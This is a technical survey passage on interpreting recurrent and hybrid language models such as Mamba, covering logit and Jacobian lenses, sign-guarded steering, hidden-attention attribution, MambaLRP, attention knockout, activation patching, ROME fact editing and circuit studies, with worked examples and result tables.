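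To test persistence more broadly, Wang and Reid gave each model lists of 80 words, such as countries, first names and cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were in the lens's top five at any layer. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the list. The residual figures for the recurrent and hybrid models are approximate, because they are the published total for both sources minus the state count.

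| Model | Words found in the residual stream | Words found in the recurrent state | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7 | not read | not read |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.1 | none present | not read |
| Mamba-1 | 0.8 | 7.5 | none present |
| Mamba-2 | 0.5 | 6.7 | none present |
| Mamba-3 | 1.0 | 5.9 | none present |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | not read |

The comparison is between Mamba's main memory and Pythia's residual stream, which isn't Pythia's main memory, so it doesn't show that Mamba remembers more of the list. Pythia doesn't have to keep earlier words in the residual stream at a comma, because attention can fetch them later from the KV cache. Both kinds of model have a residual stream, and there the lens recovered more list words from Pythia than from any of the Mambas.

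Wang and Reid took the Qwen row from their looped-transformer study, which describes Qwen3.6-27B as a standard transformer. But Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 are both hybrids, and if Qwen3.6-27B has the same design, the lens missed its recurrent states as well as its cache.

The counts also depend heavily on the method. When Wang and Reid read 23 of Mamba-2's layers instead of 63, they found 3.1 words instead of 6.7. A different calculation, which describes each state as a combination of up to 25 word directions, gave 18.6. Some of the words might also appear even though the state did not store them. After a run of cities, a model may expect another city and rank one highly that happened to be on the list. Counting the similar cities that appear but were not on the list would show how often this happens.

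### Changing the state along a word's direction

Each word in the lens has a matching direction in the state or residual stream, so a researcher can also use the lens to edit that state or stream. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and was about to answer "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

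Wang and Reid tried this kind of exchange on recurrent models and found that it often failed. An exchange swaps how strongly the two words are present, which can weaken the target if the original word's value is negative. Suppose the original word's direction is (1, 0), the target's is (0, 1) and the activation is (−3, 1). The exchange gives (1, −3), so the target's value falls from 1 to −3. Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes towards the target. If $a$ and $b$ are the directions of the original and target words, both of length one, it changes $x$ to

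$$x+|x\cdot a|\,(b-a)$$

In the example, this gives (−6, 4), so the target's value rises to 4.

The test asked models to name a member of a category, such as a country. Wang and Reid chose a different member that ranked below tenth among the possible next tokens. They then edited the middle layers at every token of the prompt and counted a success if the edit moved that member into the top five.

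| Model | Exchange, residual and state | Sign-guarded, residual and state | Sign-guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 290 of 446 |
| Mamba-2 | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 258 of 335 |
| Mamba-3 | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 662 of 728 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 489 of 621 |
| Pythia (residual only) | 242 of 399 | 298 of 399 | none present |

The state-only results show that the lens finds directions in the state that affect the model's output. In Mamba-2, random edits of the same size never succeeded, and reversing the edit made the target less likely in all 335 trials. Comparing the two methods is less conclusive because they change the activations by different amounts. Strong edits can also overshoot. In one Mamba-1 trial, the target "Brazil" ranked first after a residual edit and second after a state edit. After both edits at once,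 it ranked 11,560th, and the top token was the fragment "b".

### Saying a word and reasoning with it

Making a model say "Newton" is easier than making it answer a question as though the subject were Newton. In a second test, Wang and Reid replaced the intermediate concept of a two-step question and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about Einstein's first name, the answer should have become "Isaac", but all four models with recurrent states answered "Newton".

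In Mamba-2, sign-guarded edits to both the residual stream and the state gave the requested answer in only 6 of 90 trials. In 37 trials, the model output the new concept itself. This may be partly because the lens method finds directions that make the model more likely to say a word. A strong push along one of them may therefore produce the word before the model has used it for anything else.

In Mamba-3, editing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, although one of those already had that answer without an edit. Editing the state and residual stream together never produced it. In one trial that replaced an elephant with a snake, the state-only edit gave the requested "tongue", while the joint edit gave "snake". Adding the residual edit apparently made the model so likely to output the new concept itself that it displaced the answer.

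Sixteen of 90 is a better result than it looks, because the unedited Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the original questions correctly and may not have known many of the substituted answers. An unguarded version of the edit that used the readout-only lens did slightly better, at 19. The same edit with the full-path lens reached 12, and in Mamba-2 it reached only 1, even though Mamba-2's state was highly readable.

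Another experiment tested whether Mamba-2 needs the state content that the lens reads. At each token, in all 33 middle layers, Wang and Reid removed from the state up to ten word directions that best described it. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The residual stream may have carried the same information, or the model may have used parts of the state that these directions don't cover.

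They also injected single words into the state and asked the models to report an injected thought. The injected word became the top next token in 93 of 99 trials for Nemotron and 49 of 101 for Mamba-3, but in only 4 of 99 for Mamba-2 and none for Mamba-1. The prompt included the start of a reply claiming to have detected a thought, so the test shows that the word can reach the output, but not that a model would report the edit unprompted.

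### Small models and single tokens

The purely recurrent models in Wang and Reid's study are small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Nemotron is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Adding the state to Nemotron's residual Jacobian lens improved results in four of six tasks, and the residual lens by itself beat the simpler logit lens in only one. The models also differ in training data and ability, so differences between them can't be attributed to architecture alone.

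The scoring covers only concepts that fit in a single token, because a lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A ten-digit phone number or an unusual surname usually takes several tokens, so it has no direction of its own. A lens can show that "Seattle" is present, but not whether the state links it to the Space Needle, to someone's home address or to both. Even in the residual stream, Gurnee and colleagues found that the words their lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

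## Tracing which earlier tokens an output depends on

A lens can show that a recurrent state favours the word "Seattle", but not which earlier tokens caused this. Attribution methods estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a particular output, such as the score of the next word. In a transformer, the usual starting point is the table of attention weights. Mamba has no such table, but researchers can calculate a similar one from its gates.

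### Hidden attention in three tokens

As with the matrix states described earlier, unrolling Mamba's recurrence makes each output of a layer a weighted sum of the inputs so far. For one channel whose state is a single number, the weight of the input at token $j$ in the output at token $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}=c_i\,(a_i a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1})\,b_j$$

Here $b_j$ sets how token $j$ enters the state, each $a$ is the decay at a later token, and $c_i$ sets how the layer reads the state at token $i$. If the channel has several state entries, their weights add up. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf call the matrix of these weights hidden attention in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2025, first released in 2024).

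Suppose a channel processes three tokens with $b$ equal to 1, −1 and 0.5. The decay is 0.9 at the second token and 0.5 at the third, and $c$ is always 1.

| Output at | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | | | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | −1 | | −0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the output at token 3 is 0.9 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.9, the same value the recurrence gives.

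Softmax attention turns scores of 0, 1 and 2 into weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. These weights are always positive and sum to one, so each is a share of the total. Hidden-attention weights can be negative and can have any sum, so a weight of 0.45 can't be read as 45% of the total.

In Mamba, the weight on an earlier token also depends more on the tokens between it and the output. In softmax attention, the ratio of the weights on tokens 1 and 3 depends only on the query and the keys of those two tokens. In the Mamba example, lowering the decay at token 2 from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut the final weight on token 1 from 0.45 to 0.05 and leave the other two weights unchanged.

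The matrix doesn't attribute that effect to token 2. If token 2 had neither written anything nor caused any decay, the final output would have been 2.5 instead of 1.9. Token 2 therefore lowered the output by 0.6, but its entry in the sum is only −0.5. The remaining −0.1 comes from the decay of token 1's content at token 2, which appears in the matrix as a smaller contribution from token 1. So the weights decompose the output exactly for given gate values, but they don't predict how the output would change if one of the tokens were different.

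The same calculation works for delta-rule layers, as in the earlier example with two overlapping keys, but the studies below tested only Mamba models and transformers.

### From thousands of matrices to one map

A Mamba layer has a separate matrix for every channel. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model, has 384 channels per layer, while DeiT-Tiny, a comparable transformer, has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels to get one per layer. Averaging makes the result readable but can hide influences, since weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in two channels average to zero.

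Attention rollout, a method adapted from transformers, combines the layers. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's average, to represent what the residual stream carries past the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results together. A second method, Mamba-Attribution, also multiplies each layer's average by gradients for the predicted class and sets negative values to zero. The full matrix for a text of 1,000 tokens has a million entries per channel, but explaining a single output takes only one row, and the compute for that row grows in proportion to the length of the text.

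Ali and colleagues compared the maps of a small Mamba language model with those of a small Pythia transformer and found them similar. In both models, connections between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. However, the Mamba maps show absolute values, so they hide negative weights, one of the main differences from softmax attention.

They also tested the method on images by blacking out pixels in order of relevance and measuring the model's average accuracy. With a good relevance map, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and slowly when the least relevant are blacked out first.

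| Method | Mamba, most relevant first (lower is better) | Transformer, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first (higher is better) | Transformer, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

Mamba's accuracy was lower in five of the six comparisons, regardless of whether lower accuracy counted as a good or bad result. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches and warn against using such scores to decide which architecture is easier to explain.

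On multiple-choice science questions, the Mamba decomposition and an established transformer method scored almost the same. With the most relevant tokens restored first, Mamba with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.915 and Pythia with 1.4 billion scored 0.909. Mamba's score fell to 0.756 without the step that sets negative values to zero. However, that step makes the best-scoring map an inexact account of the computation, because the exact decomposition needs its negative terms.

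### MambaLRP and relevance that adds up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the model's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the input tokens. It is designed to keep the total the same at every layer, a property called conservation. If the score for "negative review" is 5, the relevance of all the tokens should add up to 5.

The simplest version multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. For $y=3x_1+2x_2$ this gives $3x_1$ and $2x_2$, which add up to $y$. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, showed that three components of Mamba break conservation:

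- The SiLU activation computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x=2$ the output is 1.76, but the gradient times the input is 2.18. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant brings the relevance back to 1.76.
- In the selective recurrence, the decay, write and read parameters depend on the input, so gradients that pass through them add extra relevance. The remedy is to treat these parameters as constants.
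- Mamba multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate that it computes from the same input. This doubles the relevance, just as the gradient of $x^2$ times $x$ gives $2x^2$. Treating half of the product as a constant removes the excess.

With these changes, and similar ones for normalisation layers, the method takes one forward and one backward pass. The totals still differ slightly from the output because bias terms don't belong to any token.

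Holding the recurrence's parameters constant amounts to using the hidden-attention matrix with fixed weights. In the three-token example, the tokens would receive relevances of 0.9, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the correct total of 1.9. But token 2's decay would still lower token 1's relevance, so conservation ensures that the total is right but doesn't determine how to divide it among the tokens.

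To test the maps, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed parts of the input from least to most relevant, then from most to least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output score. A larger area is better.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Images, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
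| Hidden-attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba fixes | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

The treatment of the recurrence matters most. Removing it lowered the image score from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing the gate fix lowered it to 4.022 and removing the SiLU fix lowered it to 4.618. No code was available for the hidden-attention methods on language models, so the team had to write its own version, which makes those comparisons less certain than the one on images.

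Ali and colleagues later reported the opposite ranking on a different test, which compared maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in images. Mamba-Attribution classified 74.7% of pixels correctly, against 71.2% for the LRP-based method. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found an image in which a Chinese watermark influenced the model's prediction. A map that highlights the watermark correctly shows what the model used, but it would lose points on the outline test because the watermark lies outside the object. Removing parts of the input is therefore the more relevant test here, although it creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

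Researchers can also use MambaLRP to check whether a correct answer depended on the right part of the input. In a passkey test with an instruction-tuned Mamba-2.8B, the positions of the most relevant tokens matched the position of the passkey. In another experiment, Mamba-130M continued documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the highly relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread throughout the document. For example, when the model gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, the relevant tokens included earlier dates.

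### Whether attention weights explain an output

Researchers have argued about whether attention can serve as an explanation since at least 2019, when *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation* appeared. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite both in arguing that attention-based explanations are often unreliable, partly because attention scores may not correspond to the input tokens. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the objection but note that attention has been widely used to explain transformers.

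The objection applies to Mamba too. After the first layer, a token's vector can contain information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on position 5 may reflect the word at position 1. Rollout and LRP are meant to trace influence back to the input. Testing whether they succeed requires changing something in the model or its input and checking the effect.

### Cutting paths during factual recall

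Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2023, sets the attention from one token to another to zero and measures how this affects the answer. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) does the same with the hidden-attention matrices of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In the three-token example, cutting the path from token 1 to token 3 would lower the final output from 1.9 to 1.0, but token 1 would still affect the output at token 2.

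They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model compared had completed correctly. In each run they cut paths to the last token in nine consecutive layers and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability. They moved this nine-layer window through the network to find the layers where each path mattered.

| Source of the path to the last token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
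|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Beats Music") | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation ("is owned by") | Drop, then rise, in later layers | Drop, then rise, in later layers | Drop in early layers |
| The last token itself | Drop, then sharp rise, in later layers | Little effect | Little effect |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Drop |

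The result for the subject is the most consistent, appearing in every architecture, at every model size, and in the transformers Llama 3 and Mistral. Narrower windows gave weaker effects in the same region. In the smallest models, a window of nine layers covers 37.5% of the network, so a narrower one locates the effect more precisely.

Most of the transformers also depended heavily on the first token, whatever it was, but the Mamba models didn't. Endy and colleagues connect this to earlier work on normalised attention. Softmax weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, so the first token may receive the leftover weight, whereas Mamba's hidden-attention weights can all be close to zero.

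In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The same happened in Falcon-Mamba, a larger model of the Mamba-1 type. The team does not explain the rise. A knockout puts the network in a condition that did not occur in training, so the probability can change without the loss of particular information. The drops for the subject are more convincing evidence of such a loss because they are confined to certain layers and recur across models.

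Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's features into thirds by decay rate. Cutting the path from the subject in only the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all the features, while cutting it in the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. This agrees with the gate measurements, which suggest that a minority of slow units carries information over long distances. The result is also partly expected from the arithmetic, since a fast-decaying feature has less of the subject left to remove.

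A knockout can miss information that takes another route, such as Mamba's short convolution. If the convolution covers four tokens and each word is one token, at "by" it also takes in "Music", "is" and "owned", so part of the subject would reach the last token even with its entry in the matrix set to zero. Information can also go from the subject to "owned" in one layer and from there to "by" in a later one. A small effect from a knockout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a token.

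Even a large effect does not show what information the path carried. In "Where is South by Southwest? It is located in", the last token could receive the city's name from the festival's tokens, or it could receive only the festival's identity, which later layers convert into the city's name. The hidden-attention weight could be the same in both cases, because it multiplies whatever content is there.

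## Patching, editing and steering recurrent language models

Activation patching can help identify what information a path carries, because the researcher chooses the prompt that supplies the new value and can predict how the answer should change.

### State patches and residual patches

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, run the model three times. In the clean run it reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and answers "basketball". The corrupted run replaces Jordan with Pelé, and the model answers "soccer". The patched run repeats the Pelé prompt but copies in one internal value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that value is

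$$\text{IE}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". If the three probabilities are 0.80 (clean), 0.05 (corrupted) and 0.35 (patched), the effect is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4.

In a recurrent model, the place of the patch determines how long it lasts. Suppose a layer's state is a single number, the layer keeps 90% of it at each token, and its output equals its state. A patch at token 5 adds 1 to either the state or the output:

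| Patched value | Change in the layer's output at token 5 | Token 6 | Token 7 | Token 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patch to the state affects later tokens until decay or a delta-rule correction removes it. A patch to the layer's output, or to the residual stream above it, directly affects only token 5. It can affect later tokens, and so the final answer, only if a higher layer writes the new content to its own state.

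Patching one layer's state leaves the other layers' states unchanged, so a small effect may only mean that those layers carry the same information. Patching the input to Mamba's recurrence has a different complication, because it also changes the step size and therefore how strongly the layer writes to its state.

### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma and colleagues patched the residual stream of Mamba-2.8B on 400 facts and found two sites with large effects. The early site is the last token of the subject (for example, "Jordan"), in the early and middle layers. The late site is the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. Up to layer 46, patches had a strong effect only at the subject. After that layer, patching the subject had almost no effect, while patching the last token restored the clean answer completely. By then, the necessary information from the subject had apparently reached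 the last token.

The output of the convolution and recurrence had a large effect only at the late site, as the output of attention does in GPT models. The feed-forward networks in GPT models matter only at the early site. Mamba-2.8B has no separate feed-forward networks, and none of its components had a strong effect at the early site alone.

The team also restored the subject's clean vector while holding one component at its corrupted values. At the subject's last token, holding the layer outputs reduced the effect most, followed by the gates and then the recurrence. The block's design explains part of this ranking, because the layer output combines the gate and the recurrence, so holding it blocks both.

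Another test replaced the model's step from subject to answer with a linear map fitted on five examples. The map retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Patching lasts for one run, whereas editing changes the model's weights and so affects every later text. Sharma and colleagues used ROME, a method developed for transformers that treats a weight matrix $W$ as a store of keys and values. It takes the vector $k$ that enters the matrix at the subject's last token and searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then adds a rank-one matrix to $W$ so that $k$ produces approximately $v_*$. The simplest matrix that does this gives

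$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk)\,k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

This applies the delta rule at full strength to the weights instead of the state, so editing one fact can disturb others whose inputs aren't perpendicular to $k$.

The test set had 2,000 false facts, such as Emmanuel Macron being president of England. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, how often this held for paraphrases, and how often similar subjects kept their correct answers. A single low value pulls this mean down sharply, so percentages of 100, 90 and 30 give a score of 55.

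Edits to the matrix feeding the recurrence, the gate's matrix and the block's output matrix all scored well across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Gate edits failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to the gate or output matrix after about layer 43 generalised less well to paraphrases.

By this measure, an edit succeeds if the new answer ranks above the old one, so it can succeed even when the new answer isn't the model's top answer. A successful edit also doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Edits to three different matrices in many layers all worked, and earlier research on transformers found that the locations identified by patching aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

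### Names in layer 39

In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the fact comes from the weights, so a task that depends on the text itself is a better test of recurrent memory. In indirect object identification, a model reads text such as "Ann, Ben and Cara went to the shop. Cara and Ann gave a book to" and has to answer "Ben". Earlier work on GPT-2 small used a version with two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that this work traced the right answer to "name-mover" attention heads and found other heads that suppress the repeated name.

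In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters that solves about 96% of their three-name prompts. They changed one name and patched the input to each layer at each token. Patching the inputs to layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

To find which layers pass information between tokens, they fed values from the changed prompt into every layer's convolution and recurrence. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for each sentence template and each kind of name change. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Most of what layer 0 contributes therefore seems to happen within single tokens.

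In layer 39, patching the state had an effect from the token after the changed name through the end of the prompt, while patching the output had an effect only at the final token. The layer apparently holds the names in its state for the rest of the sentence, which output patches alone would not have shown, and adds them to the residual stream when the model has to answer.

The effect starts one token late because layer 39's convolution moves each name forward by one position before the recurrence writes it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the model does this.

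They also edited the names. For each name in each position, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter layer 39's recurrence. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the intended name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were largely interchangeable, but they worked poorly in the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time, so the model represents a repeated name differently from a new one. An earlier layer must have marked the repetition, because layer 39's convolution reaches back only two tokens.

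Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take the successful edits as evidence that the state stores names linearly, with each name adding its own direction. But they edited the recurrence's input, which also sets its gates, so the edits don't test this directly. They do show that a small, known change at one layer is enough to control the answer. How the earlier layers mark repetitions and how the later ones decode the answer are still unknown.

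### Gathering and aggregating

Multiple-choice questions require a similar kind of recall, because the model has to find the letter attached to the right option. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a mechanism with two steps:

1. A gather head collects the tokens of each option, such as "B", "." and "Access Point", into the vector at the line break that ends the option.
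2. In a later layer, an aggregate head reads these line breaks from the final token and gives the most weight to the one for the correct option.

They looked for these heads by removing layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. Scores on tests of knowledge fell steadily, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed nearly constant until it collapsed at one layer. In the shortened model just before that point, one gather head in layer 16 and one aggregate head in layer 17 were enough for the full score:

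| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Bick and colleagues had already removed the other heads in those two layers, along with all later layers, so nothing could compensate. In the complete model, removing either the gather head or the aggregate head did much less damage. When the model had to look up one of 20 dictionary entries, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

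The team then tested Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, which have no attention. They shortened each model in the same way and, in the remaining heads, blocked every connection that the two-step account doesn't require. Each model kept its MMLU score. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, which may explain why its heads appear in the same layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is therefore better evidence that a recurrent model can develop this mechanism on its own.

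The aggregate heads in the recurrent models are less precise, because they also put weight on tokens next to the line breaks. The recurrent models need more of these heads, too. One gave the shortened Llama 98% of its score, while Llamba needed two for 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four for 86%.

Replacing recurrent parts with attention gave more direct evidence. Bick and colleagues trained a version of Llamba in which each layer separately imitated the matching Llama layer. This version scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Putting Llama's strongest aggregate head back into layer 17 raised the score to 44%, and adding a second head raised it to 50%. Replacing most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. The two heads recovered half of the gap, but in a model whose layers had never been trained together.

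In complete models, the comparison is less clear:

| Model | MMLU, intact | 10 heads disabled | 30 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 60.3% | 53.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.7% |
| Llamba-3B | 52.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7% | 59.6% | 58.1% |

Bick and colleagues conclude that recurrent models spread recall over many weak heads, so removing a few has little effect. Llamba-8B fits this account, but removing the first ten heads hurt Llamba-3B more than it hurt either Llama model. The small losses in Llamba-8B could also mean that the search missed some of the heads that matter.

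### How small models link a key to its value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on associative recall with 32 pairs. In a short example, the model reads "A 4 B 3 C 6", then "B", and has to answer 3. They replaced the relevant key, the first "B", with another symbol, removing the information needed to answer. They then restored one token's original vector between the first and second layers. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the widest models.

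| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the attention model, the first layer attaches the key to its value, so the vector at "3" also contains "B". The second layer finds that vector when the query arrives. This two-layer mechanism is called induction, and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, also uses it. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer reaches the query after one layer.

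Further patches inside Mamba's layers showed that Mamba also solves the task in two steps. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution carried the key forward to the *next* key. In the example, information about "B" reaches "C", where the convolution also takes in "3". The recurrence then only has to store and retrieve the combination. Mamba failed to learn the task when its convolution was missing or covered only the current token. The forward shift resembles the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in layer 39 of a model trained on ordinary text. That shift might also serve to combine a name with its neighbours.

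Bick and colleagues describe this study as finding that transformers link keys to values while recurrent models retrieve answers directly. They attribute the difference from their own results to the study's shallow models and synthetic task. The finding about convolutions removes much of the disagreement, since both accounts now have a local step that combines nearby tokens and a long-range step that retrieves the result. The accounts still differ over which component does the local step. A convolution over four tokens can join a key to an adjacent value, but it can't collect a long answer option.

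A second task used by Arora, Rathi and colleagues suggests that the component could vary because the mechanism a recurrent model learns depends on the task as well as the architecture. In this task, a tree structure links the items, so related items can be several tokens apart. Without convolutions, Mamba still learned the task, reaching 93.4% at the largest width, and it used the same two-layer method as attention.

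### Sparse features and transcoders

Patching requires the researcher to choose a concept, such as a name, in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts automatically. They are small networks that learn to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few directions in a large learned set:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any one token. If a direction $d_j$ is active mainly on names of cities, for example, the researcher labels it a city feature. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses this method to compare Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. Mamba has 24 layers, twice as many as Pythia, because each Mamba block serves as both an attention layer and a feed-forward network. Features therefore can't simply be matched layer by layer.

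A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features to predict a component's output from its input. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a blog report, fits one to each block of a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. One feature activated on "I'm so" when the preceding sentence was about eating toast for breakfast, and the model then predicted "hungry". Without that sentence, the model's top prediction was "excited", but artificially activating the feature changed it to "hungry". Activating the feature also made the model continue openings such as "Once upon a time" with stories about food.

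The report traces the feature back through a channel of the first layer's recurrence to the word "eat". The evidence for this path is weaker than the evidence for the feature's effect, because the published tests switch the feature on but never block the path. The tracing method also treats the convolution as if it only rescaled each token's vector, which the author acknowledges is a crude approximation. This leaves out the movement of information between tokens that the patching studies found in Mamba's convolutions.

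### Adding directions to activations

Steering can use a direction from a lens, as in the word edits described earlier, or one computed from examples, as in contrastive activation addition. In this method, the researcher averages a model's activations on examples of a behaviour, subtracts the average on examples of its opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates text. Paulo and colleagues showed that the method also works on Mamba and explored using the recurrent state for steering.

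The arithmetic of steering a state differs from that of steering the residual stream. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at every token shifts each token's vector by $\delta$ at that layer. Adding $\delta$ to a state at every token accumulates. If the layer keeps a fraction $a$ of its state per token, the shift after $n$ tokens is

$$\delta\,\frac{1-a^n}{1-a}$$

If $\delta$ is added to a head's state at every token, its accumulated contribution levels off at $2\delta$ with a decay of 0.5. With a decay of 0.99, the contribution reaches $63\delta$ after 100 tokens and approaches $100\delta$. The same intervention can therefore be mild in a head whose state decays quickly and overwhelming in one whose state decays slowly. Adding $\delta$ only once avoids the build-up, but the effect then fades at each head's own rate.

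### Scaling a supposed bottleneck

Researchers can also steer a model to improve its performance. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a place in Mamba-130M where too much information passes through too few parameters. They chose layer 20 because their measure of how widely a layer's parameters contribute peaked there, at 1.19 compared with 1.04 for layers 0 to 18. Within that layer, they selected activations that varied strongly across texts and whose removal worsened next-word predictions or barely changed them. They multiplied 435 of these activations by 5 and another 155 by 2, factors they had tuned on general text.

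Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% on six benchmarks without tuning for any of them. Their paper gives this as the average over seven models, but the conference abstract of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models* gives the same figure for five. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so both figures can be right only if one is relative and the other is in percentage points.

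The case for a real bottleneck depends partly on whether it matters which activations are scaled. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, scaling the selected activations in layer 20 gave 72.5%, compared with 67.0% for random activations in that layer and 59% to 69% for the neighbouring layers. But the unmodified model also scored 72.5%, so scaling the selected activations didn't improve the score, while scaling the others lowered it. Yet elsewhere the paper reports a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark.

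The intervention is also broad. It scales 590 of 768 activations (77%), so it mostly increases layer 20's contribution relative to the other layers. That could help a small model for many reasons. For example, training might have left the layer's contribution too weak, even if no information was being lost there. The paper also explains its selected activations by their sensitivity to Mamba's step size, but the steered models include Hyena, which has no such step size.

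The long-context benchmarks also do not test memory over long distances here. The team used 1,000 tokens for RULER, cut LongBench v2 to 256 and limited Long Range Arena to 100. On the shortened LongBench v2, unmodified Mamba-130M already had an accuracy of 100%.

Mohan and colleagues then trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on most of these tests. They made seven changes, including several time scales and a form of sparse attention, but didn't test them separately. Sparse attention alone could improve recall by giving the model another route to earlier text, whether or not layer 20 had been a bottleneck.

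A higher score would be better evidence for the explanation if it also predicted which answers should change. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso met that standard by specifying the new name before making their edits. A comparable test for layer 20 would identify specific facts that the layer fails to pass on, then check whether scaling makes those facts available to later layers and corrects the answers that depend on them without changing other answers.

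## Separating attention from recurrence in hybrid models

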